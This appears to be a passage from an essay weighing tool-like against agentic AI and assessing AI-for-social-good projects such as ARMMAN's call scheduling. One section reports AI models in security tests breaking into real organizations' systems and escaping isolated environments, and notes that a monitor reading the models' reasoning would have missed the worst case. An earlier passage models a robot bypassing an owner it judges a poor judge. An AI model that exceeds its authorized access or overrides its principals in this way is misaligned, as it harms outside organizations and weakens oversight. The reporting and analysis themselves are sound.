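The result depends on her being a reasonably good judge. If she makes the wrong choice a fraction *ε* of the time, asking is worth

*6 − 10ε*

which beats going ahead only when *ε* is below 0.4. A robot that considers its owner a poor judge therefore has a reason to bypass her, and more capable machines will probably find more people to be poor judges. The signalling-game paper also finds fault with the earlier mathematics, partly because in one version the robot doesn't learn the person's preferences at all.

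Russell lists further difficulties. People don't always act on their preferences, and a machine that assumed they did would conclude that the loser of a chess game had wanted to lose. Different people also have different preferences. These change over time, so it might be easier for a machine to change them than to satisfy them. Researchers would have to rebuild each branch of AI without the assumption of a fixed, known objective. The resulting machines would also be less convenient, since a machine that is uncertain about its objective stops to ask and avoids changing things whose value it doesn't know.

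Even if the theory worked, some developers might not use it. Russell compares enforcing its use to stopping malicious software, which governments have not managed to do. He also fears that people with perfectly obedient machines would gradually forget how to run their own civilization.

### Whether tools stay tools

The most influential objection to tool AI appeared in 2016, before most of these proposals. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that agents will outperform tools, so people will turn their tools into agents. Branwen was answering Holden Karnofsky, who had offered Google Maps as the model for safe AI because it works out the best routes and leaves the driver to choose. Karnofsky described a tool as displaying the best action it has calculated and an agent as carrying that action out, so a programmer can often turn a tool into an agent in an afternoon.

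Branwen's economic argument starts with the limit that human approval puts on speed. If approval takes up a fraction *h* of the time a process needs, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times faster. A better machine can therefore at most double the speed when approval takes half the time, and increase it tenfold when approval takes a tenth. A firm that trades shares in microseconds can't wait for a person at all. Branwen adds that people who approve a machine's decisions lose their skill and may end up introducing more errors than they catch. Chess players who teamed up with programs in the 1990s chose most of the moves themselves, but within about ten years many games were decided by human blunders, including clicking on the wrong square.

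He also claims that agents will be more intelligent, because a system that can choose which data to study, which experiment to run and how long to think will learn more than one that takes whatever people give it. And an agent can always behave like a tool by only giving advice, so in principle it should never do worse than a tool. This argument covers how well the agent does its task but leaves out the damage it can do while learning when not to act.

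A related post, *Tools want to become agents*, adds that a tool AI might recommend being turned into an agent. If its owner asks for the best plan using all her resources, the most useful of them may be the AI itself.

The economic prediction has held up very well. Developers let chatbots browse, click and run programs, and programmers who switched from conversational assistants to agents produced more code. Genewein and colleagues mention agents translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and finding and drafting fixes for nearly a thousand security vulnerabilities in the Linux operating system. Few customers would have paid for advice on how to do this work by hand. Drexler was wrong to expect so little demand for general agents, although most commercial agents still do limited jobs, much as he imagined.

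Branwen's claim about intelligence has held up only partly. Today's agents learned most of what they know by predicting text, which involves no action in the world. They do work better when they can search for information and test their own results, as he would expect. But AlphaFold became very useful without taking any actions, because biologists only wanted to know the shapes of proteins.

So the objection defeats any plan that relies on companies choosing tools voluntarily, but it is much weaker against plans that rely on laws. Hospitals, for example, still wait for a doctor to sign a prescription that a machine could issue sooner, because the law requires it. Aguirre can accept everything Branwen says about the market and treat it as a reason for regulation. Bengio and colleagues expect people to build agents, so they offer their system as a check on those agents.

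### Security tests that reached real systems

Testing how well AI models can hack is a useful application, because a developer who doesn't know what its model can do will find it hard to prepare defences or decide whether to release the model. In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models doing such tests had broken into real organizations' computer systems.

In each test, the model had to retrieve hidden information from a target in a fictional scenario. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a set-up error had left the connection open. The models worked alone for about 10 to 34 hours per run. Some repeatedly described the systems they reached as part of a simulation, despite considerable evidence that they were real. Another recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. In the fourth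 incident, an early version of a model broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

Anthropic found that the models' reasoning favoured whatever let them continue, and that they were recklessly willing to do harm to finish the task. It found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempt to hide what they had done. The models were therefore not the self-preserving machines of the loss-of-control argument, but their behaviour does fit its first two steps, in which a capable system pursues an objective in ways its operators never intended.

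The faulty connection isn't the whole explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which a Claude model took unauthorized actions online after testers deliberately gave it internet access. The problem also extended beyond Anthropic. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

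The incidents are also a rough test of the proposals. The tasks were limited in the way Drexler recommends, but that did little good once the models could reach systems outside the exercise. The evidence for Russell's idea is mixed. When researchers reran one model with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, it went ahead much less often, as a machine that is learning what people want should. Another model stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous, and a machine that explains away signs of what people want can't learn from them.

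Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but a monitor that read the models' written reasoning would have missed the worst incident, because that reasoning would have led it to classify the situation as not real. In a simulation of that incident, newer models took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for the model involved.

Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to attack anything and the usual safeguards are on. But it is judging its own products, and METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate.

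### Harm from machines with one job

A machine that can do only one thing won't take over a country, but it can do serious damage. The flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX and Epic's sepsis warning tool both had narrow, worthwhile purposes, and both failed. Failures like these are worse when the system acts quickly. Branwen mentions Knight Capital, a trading firm whose automated system ran up losses before its staff could find the fault and step in.

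Some narrow systems do harm by succeeding at the wrong objective. Russell's example is the fairly simple software that chooses social media posts to maximize clicks. He says it has pushed the political views of hundreds of millions of people towards extremes, though researchers disagree about how large that effect is. The example shows how a program with no understanding of politics could still affect it, because so many people use the program every day.

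Surveillance systems and weapons can do harm while doing exactly what their owners want. Neither a camera network that recognizes faces and helps a government track its critics nor a drone that finds and attacks vehicles needs general intelligence. Branwen describes how a shortage of drone pilots and the pressure of operations push the US military towards giving people less control. He says that by 2019 Pentagon papers were discussing autonomous weapons whose actions people would review only afterwards. The people these machines watch or attack need laws about who may own the machines and for what purposes, because making the machines obey their owners more reliably would not protect those people.

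More human control isn't always safer. Branwen notes that human error now causes most airline accidents, and doubts that pilots who supervise an autopilot make flights safer overall. For a narrow machine in a well-understood setting, engineers can compare accident rates with and without a person in charge, but nobody has comparable records for a general agent, which may face situations no earlier agent has faced.

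### What restraint would cost

Delay also harms people, because some die of diseases that a more capable AI might help cure, and a richer world could cope better with epidemics and failed harvests. Russell, who is himself concerned about AI, estimates that if general-purpose AI gave everyone on Earth a standard of living that only 12% of Americans now exceed, world output would rise almost tenfold, from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year. He puts the present value of the extra income at $13.5 quadrillion. His estimate assumes only wider and better use of existing inventions, so models that now produce original scientific results might add more.

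Aguirre answers that scientists with good tools could achieve most of this. He accepts that cures would take longer, which he calls "a real cost". But he argues that people can still have the benefits of AGI later if they wait, and that they may lose everything by rushing.

The disagreement depends partly on how much a delay in building general AI would reduce the risk of catastrophe, and on how many lives specialized tools could save in the meantime. As a rough calculation, suppose that general AI would save six million lives a year and that nothing else would save those people, so a ten-year delay would lose 60 million lives. Counting only the roughly eight billion people now alive, the delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by more than 60 million ÷ 8 billion, or 0.75 percentage points. If specialized tools could save half of those 60 million people,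 the threshold falls to about 0.38 points.

People who died during the delay would not get the benefits later. Nobody knows either of the main numbers. Many researchers put the risk from superintelligence above 10%, according to surveys cited by Bengio and colleagues, but the relevant number is how much a delay would reduce that risk. The reduction could be large if laboratories used the ten years to learn how to control such systems. It could be close to zero if they just waited for the rules to expire, or if other countries kept developing them.

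### Rivals who do not hold back

A government that restrains its own laboratories may let a rival take the lead. The rival could then gain a military or economic advantage, and everyone would still face the dangers of the system it built. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this problem and see worldwide coordination as the only solution. They hope an agreement would be easier to reach if safer systems offered most of the same benefits.

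The argument for racing to build superintelligence assumes that the winner would control it. If that is true, each country has a reason to race whatever the other does. Aguirre disagrees and says a superintelligence would take power for itself instead of giving it to the country that built it. On his view the winner gains nothing, so even a selfish government should want to stop. But governments would have to believe this, and even then they might keep racing. Bengio and colleagues point to the Cuban Missile Crisis, when the United States and the Soviet Union, each seeking an advantage over the other, risked a nuclear war that neither could have wanted.

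It is also unclear how far the two leading countries, the United States and China, are pursuing the same goal. Speakers at the Capitol meeting cautioned against describing them as running the same race, according to the Federation of American Scientists. American companies emphasize frontier breakthroughs, while China's "AI Plus" strategy focuses more on spreading AI through existing industries. This difference might leave room for an agreement, although China's government supports embodied AI partly as a route to AGI.

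An agreement would need inspections. It helps that chips are easier to count than programs and that few companies can make the best ones, but falling computing costs make inspection harder. Genewein and colleagues calculate that, at a conservative rate of improvement, AI work that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Inspectors who could watch a few giant data centres now might then have to watch thousands of ordinary ones.

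Some precautions help a country even if no rival takes them. Aguirre suggests a government programme on the scale of Apollo to rewrite important software so that engineers can prove it is secure, with AI tools doing much of the work. A country that did this would be harder to attack with any AI, including its own.

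## How research that starts from a social problem works and fails

A machine can be narrow, obedient and safe and still help nobody. Researchers who put applications first need a dependable way to get from a social problem to a system that reduces it. The work usually has seven steps, though teams often have to go back and repeat some of them:

1. Choose a problem.
2. Ask the people affected what would help.
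3. Decide whether the problem calls for a machine at all.
4. Define the outcome that will count as success.
5. Build the system.
6. Test it where people will use it.
7. Hand it over to someone who will maintain it.

Academic careers reward only some of the steps in this kind of research. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (Wilder and Zhou, 2025) argues that reviewers most readily praise projects that both invent a new method and put it to use. A team may therefore steer a charity towards a problem that needs a new algorithm, even when the charity would gain more from advice on using a standard one. Many researchers also treat deployment as the end of the project, which leaves them little reason to find out whether the system did any good.

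### Which mothers to phone

ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, phones pregnant women and new mothers with recorded health messages. Each lasts a minute or two and suits the stage of the pregnancy or the age of the baby. About 90% of the women live below the World Bank's international poverty line. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that roughly 22% drop out within three months. Health workers can phone women to encourage them and sort out difficulties, but there are far more women than the workers can reach.

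The problem therefore came from the charity, but the researchers' first solution, a model that predicted who would drop out, was wrong. Mate, Madaan and colleagues (2021), in *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, explain that such a model can flag a very large number of women without showing whom to phone this week. The woman most likely to drop out also may not be the one a call would persuade to stay. The team found a better method only after several rounds of design with ARMMAN.

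Those discussions involved ARMMAN's staff, who know the mothers well and discouraged repeated calls to the same woman. The mothers had less say. They could request a call, but the researchers did not interview them or collect their feedback during the first field study. Some might have asked for something else, such as messages when the family's phone is free.

For the third step, the team planned to compare its algorithm with having health workers phone women in the order they enrolled, which requires only a list that any office could keep. If the list worked well enough, ARMMAN wouldn't need an algorithm.

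ARMMAN uses engagement as its outcome and counts a woman as engaged in a given week if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. The phone system records this automatically, so no extra data collection is needed. But a woman can listen to advice about iron tablets without taking them. Wilder and Zhou warn that researchers often choose outcomes that a digital platform already records, and ask researchers to show how those outcomes relate to people's welfare.

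### How the scheduling works

Mathematicians call this kind of choice a *restless multi-armed bandit* problem. A gambler with many slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", and few coins has to decide which ones to play. Here each woman is a machine and each phone call is a coin. The machines are "restless" because a woman may start or stop listening whether or not anyone phones her.

For each woman, the system estimates the chance that she will listen next week. The chance depends on whether she listened this week and whether a health worker phones her, so there are four numbers to estimate. A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the system needs all of them. Neither Asha nor Meena listened this week. A call would raise Asha's chance of listening next week from 10% to 50%, and Meena's from 50% to 90%, so the immediate gain is the same. But Asha tends to stay as she is. Once she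 is listening, she has a 90% chance of continuing each week. Meena comes and goes, and has only a 70% chance of continuing. If *d* is the immediate gain, *p* the chance of continuing and *q* the chance of starting again without a call, one call adds an average of

*d / (1 − p + q)*

weeks of listening. That is two weeks for Asha and half a week for Meena, so the health worker should phone Asha.

The real system gives each woman a score, called a Whittle index, that also takes later calls into account. The score is the smallest imaginary payment for not phoning her that would make a planner indifferent between phoning her and not. Health workers phone the women with the highest scores. Finding the best possible schedule for thousands of women would take far too much computing, but the index is quick to calculate and usually works well. In the team's simulations, a method that looked only one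 week ahead could do worse than phoning women at random.

Few women had received a call, so it was hard to predict from one woman's records how she would respond. Mate and colleagues pooled the records of 4,238 earlier participants and sorted the women into 40 groups, putting together those whose listening changed in similar ways without calls. A second program used registration details, such as age, education and income, to predict which group a new woman belonged to. With 40 groups and two states, listening or not, there are only 80 possible scores, so ARMMAN could look them up without buying powerful computers.

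### The field study

The researchers randomly divided 23,003 women into three groups of almost equal size. An algorithm scheduled health workers' calls to the first group, calls to the second followed the order of enrolment, and the third received no such calls. For seven weeks from 26 April 2021, the health workers phoned an average of 225 women a week from each of the first two groups, without knowing which group a woman was in. By the end they had phoned about 20% of the women in each of these two groups.

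Listening declined in all three groups, as it usually does. For each week, Mate and colleagues counted how many fewer women were listening than at the start, then added up these shortfalls. The total was 1,944 in the group without calls. The algorithm prevented 622 of these losses, or 32%. Phoning in order of enrolment prevented 101, or 5%, which could easily have been due to chance.

The case for the algorithm depends on whether it beat the simple list. The algorithm's losses were 28% lower, with a *p*-value of 0.098, meaning that a difference this large would turn up about one time in ten even if the two methods were equally good. Mate and colleagues call this significant, but most researchers want no more than one time in twenty. In the first week, all of the algorithm's calls went to women who had stopped listening, compared with only 64% of the list's calls. Simply phoning only such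 women might have achieved part of the gain, but the trial didn't test that rule. Wilder and Zhou recommend comparisons with very simple rules for this reason. The algorithm probably also chose well among these women, since 31% of those it picked in the first week were listening by week seven, compared with 14% of those on the list.

The benefit was also smaller than 32% may sound, at about one extra week of listening for every 12 women in the group, or 0.4 weeks per call. It is still worthwhile for a charity that already pays people to make calls and only needs to decide whom to phone.

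### What has happened since

ARMMAN began using the system in April 2022 under the name SAHELI, Hindi for "female friend", and it served more than 350,000 mothers. The original version was trained to predict women's behaviour accurately, and it then worked out a schedule from those predictions. The researchers later switched to *decision-focused learning*, which trains the system on how well the resulting schedule would have done, so a prediction error counts only if it makes the schedule worse. Verma and colleagues report a trial with 9,000 women in which the new method reduced the decline in listening by 31% and the older method reduced it by 10%. The older method had done much better in 2021, so the percentage from any one trial deserves some caution.

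Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Listenership*, tested whether the calls also improved health. They began with 34,453 women in three cohorts and later surveyed some of the women health workers had phoned and similar women nobody had phoned. The interviewers didn't know who had been phoned. In the first two cohorts, 28% of the phoned women were still taking iron after giving birth, compared with 23% of the others. For calcium, the figures were 31% and 24%. The phoned women also did better on a question about their baby's weight, 84% to 77%.

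These results are weak evidence of better health. The survey had 23 questions, so about one would probably show a significant difference by luck at the usual one-in-twenty threshold. Only the questions on calcium and birth weight did, and neither would pass a strict correction for the number of questions. The birth-weight question is also odd because only answers of 2.5 kilograms or more counted as correct, so a mother who accurately reported a smaller baby scored nothing. In both groups, 99% said they knew the weight. The team found no significant difference in the third cohort. The phoned group also included only women who had answered the health worker's call, and they may be more likely to take their tablets anyway.

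Changing when the recorded messages go out is cheaper, because it requires no extra health workers. Kilkari, the Indian government's programme, has more than 10 million registered mothers and phones them at random times. Dasgupta, Maniyar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Call*, used a related algorithm to learn when each woman tends to answer. In a trial with about 13,000 women, the women answered 46.3% of the calls timed by the algorithm and 44.8% of the others. The gain is small but unlikely to be due to chance. Kilkari already tries each message up to nine times, so part of the benefit is probably fewer wasted calls rather than better-informed mothers.

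ARMMAN's system suited the last of the seven steps because it fitted into work the charity was already doing. At the start of each week, it sent a list to the health workers' phones. Wilder and Zhou cite research on public agencies which found that the pilot projects that lasted were those that used existing services and needed no new resources. But somebody still has to keep the model up to date. *Decision-Focused Evaluation* (2023) describes two follow-up studies in 2022, and for each one the researchers trained the system on data from the previous study. The joint project ended in the summer of 2025, and Verma and colleagues don't report who updates the model now or whether ARMMAN still uses the system.

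### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, which doctors can often prevent if they find the damage early. Thailand has about 1,500 ophthalmologists for roughly 4.5 million patients with diabetes. Nurses there photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures to a specialist. Most nurses felt able to tell whether disease was present, though *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) found that their skill varied. Google had a system that graded such photographs very accurately in the laboratory. The system had a narrow purpose, a clear measure of success and an obvious group of people to help.

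Beede and colleagues watched the system in use and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics, which, according to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, were in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai. Problems often arose before the software graded a photograph. Nurses took the photographs in ordinary, busy clinics, and the system rejected those it classed as too poor to grade. It also worked over the internet, so a slow connection held up the queue.

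Laboratory accuracy doesn't account for either problem, because it covers only the pictures that the system grades. Suppose the system is right about 95% of the photographs it accepts but rejects one in five. Only 76% of patients then get a correct answer on the spot, and the clinic has to photograph those with rejected pictures again or refer them to a specialist, who may be a long journey away. The nurses could have warned the engineers about the lighting and the internet connection before anyone installed the system.

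A larger trial had more encouraging results. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk et al.) reports on 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme. The system detected sight-threatening disease with 94.7% accuracy, so its performance carried over from the laboratory. It referred 31.5% of the patients, including some with unreadable photographs or poor eyesight. Retina specialists also checked every image as a sensible precaution, so the trial couldn't show whether the system saves them time, which is the main reason Thailand would want one.

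### Care robots in Japanese nursing homes

Japanese officials expect a shortage of 570,000 care workers by 2040. The government has paid companies to develop care robots and, since 2015, has given local governments money they can use to help nursing homes buy the robots.

The anthropologist James Wright studied these efforts for his book *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), which he and his colleague Danely discuss in *Relatives and Robots*. He spent time at a nursing home that tried out three robots, including a lifting device called Hug. He writes, in a passage quoted in Asian Robotics Review's *Are Eldercare Robots Ineffective?*, that the robots "themselves required care". Staff had to fetch them, clean them, start them, explain them to residents again and again, watch them in use and put them away. Hundt (2024), in a review of the book titled *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?*,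 adds that the home eventually returned the robots and that they had undermined the most meaningful parts of the job. Lifting someone out of bed, for example, is also a chance to talk to her. Wright also visited a robotics laboratory, where the engineers didn't ask care workers for their views.

A survey of 857 nursing homes suggests that robots do help staff. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) used data from 2017, when 26% of the homes had at least one robot. As with factories, comparing homes with and without robots could mislead, because a home may buy a robot when it can't find workers. The researchers therefore used differences in how many robots local governments planned to subsidize, which ranged from none to more than one per nursing home. The areas with generous plans seemed broadly similar to the others otherwise, so if their homes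 also had more staff, the robots were probably the reason.

In a simple comparison, homes with robots had 3% to 8% more staff. The method based on subsidies produced much higher estimates, of 28% more care workers and 39% more nurses. Managers of homes with robots were also less likely to report trouble keeping staff.

*Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*, a summary from Shorenstein APARC, the Stanford centre where Eggleston works, goes too far in saying the method could "confidently isolate" the effects of robots. The whole increase in staff was among employees on flexible contracts, many of them part-time. The survey didn't record hours, so a home that replaced one full-time worker with two half-time ones would appear to have grown. The homes were nearly full and their revenue didn't grow measurably faster, so it is hard to see how they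 could have paid for a quarter more labour. An earlier version of the study by Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka also found that robots reduced the monthly wages of regular nurses. They considered this consistent with a lighter workload, but the nurses may not have seen it as an improvement.

Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston found in *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* that nursing homes with robots used physical restraints less and had fewer cases of pressure ulcers, the sores that people get from lying still too long. But they also found more falls in homes with mobility robots, which help residents move around by themselves.

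Wright and the economists may both be right, because they mostly studied different machines. The most common robots in the survey, found in 15% of the homes, were monitors that alert staff when a resident gets out of bed or falls. About 8% had robots that help with lifting, and 3% had robots that talk to residents or keep them company. Staff don't have to fetch a bed sensor or explain it twice a day. Lee and colleagues found that monitors had the strongest link with employment and retention.

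The two kinds of research also drew on different people. In January 2020, Eggleston and colleagues surveyed more than 700 managers about robots, and over 85% agreed that lifting robots reduced physical strain. Wright watched the staff who had to use the machines. A lifting robot can reduce the strain on a worker's back and still take longer than lifting by hand, and a manager is more likely to hear about the reduced strain than the extra time.

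### Robots and the UN goals

In 2015 the United Nations adopted 17 Sustainable Development Goals for 2030, covering areas such as poverty, hunger, health and climate. In *Meeting sustainable development goals via robotics and autonomous systems*, Guenat and colleagues (2022) asked 102 experts from around the world how robots and autonomous systems might help or hinder each goal. The experts expected these machines to take over or support human work, reach remote places and make monitoring easier. They also feared that robots would widen inequality, damage the environment, reduce privacy and freedom where governance is weak, and draw money away from methods already known to work.

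These are predictions, and a list of them can't show whether the benefits will outweigh the harms. Both often come from the same feature of a machine. A monitor that alerts a night nurse to a fall also records when a resident gets up to use the toilet. A mobility robot that gives someone more independence also gives her more chances to fall. Funders therefore can't expect to sort robots into good and bad ones before anybody has used them.

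### When a machine may be the wrong remedy

The experts' fear about money is close to the complaint about *solutionism*, a word the writer Evgeny Morozov popularized for treating a social problem as if a technical device could solve it. Japan's care robots are a good test of that complaint. Care workers there earned an average of 965 yen an hour in 2017, only 7% above the average minimum wage. Eggleston and colleagues note that people often blame the shortage of workers on low pay and the physical strain of the work. Robots can reduce only the strain. The subsidy for one robot was typically up to 100,000 yen, which would have paid for about 100 hours of care. A good robot lasts much longer than that, so the subsidy could still be a bargain. But the government sets nursing homes' prices, which makes it hard for them to raise wages, and officials may find it easier to subsidize robots than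 to raise those prices.

Ben Green, then a doctoral student at Harvard, made a broader criticism in *"Good" Isn't Good Enough* (2019) and a longer essay, *Data Science as Political Action* (2018, later revised). He argues that computer scientists who work for "social good" rarely define it. They assume everyone agrees crime and poverty are bad, and start building. Some projects under this label help the public hold the police to account, while others help the police decide which crimes are gang-related. People in heavily policed neighbourhoods may well think the second kind does harm. In *AI for Not Bad* (2019), Moore, who worked at an AI institute in Mumbai, also found the term too vague to judge projects by. VentureBeat's *No, AI is not for social good* (2019) suggests asking which good a project serves, for whom, and whether only AI can do it.

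Green's more serious charge is that a small improvement can make a larger one harder. In many American courts, defendants have to pay money to stay out of jail until their trial, so poor people remain locked up. Some reformers wanted to replace these payments with software that predicts who will be arrested again or miss a court date. Others wanted to stop jailing people before trial. The software might help courts choose more fairly whom to jail, but using it assumes that courts should keep jailing people who haven't been convicted, and more accurate predictions can't settle whether they should. More than 100 advocacy groups opposed such software in 2018, and in 2020 the Pretrial Justice Institute, which had long promoted it, reversed its position.

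Green compares this way of working to a *greedy algorithm*, which always takes the step that looks best at the moment. Such an algorithm can miss a better solution if reaching it requires steps that look worse at first.

The usual reply is that a project can be worth doing even if it falls short of the ideal. Political reform can take decades or fail, and a pregnant woman in Mumbai can't wait until India has enough health workers. A programmer who declines to help her in the meantime doesn't bring reform any closer. Green accepts that such projects can do good, but he wants people to compare them with other possible reforms, not just with doing nothing.

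ARMMAN's system does fairly well on that test. A woman can ignore the call or leave the programme, and if ARMMAN can afford more health workers next year, it can hire them and keep using the list. Risk scores for defendants do worse, because defendants can't refuse them and a court that has bought the software has one more reason to keep jailing people before trial. The case for imperfect help is strongest when people can refuse it and when it leaves better remedies open.

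Even so, choosing whom to phone involves a view about what is good. The system favours women who are likely to start listening again, so a woman who hardly ever responds gets a low score, although she may need help the most. The researchers checked whether the system was fair to women with different levels of education and income. *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) explains that ARMMAN doesn't record caste or religion, so the researchers couldn't directly check fairness by either. If ARMMAN prioritised the women who are hardest to reach, fewer women would listen overall, but some people would think that fairer.
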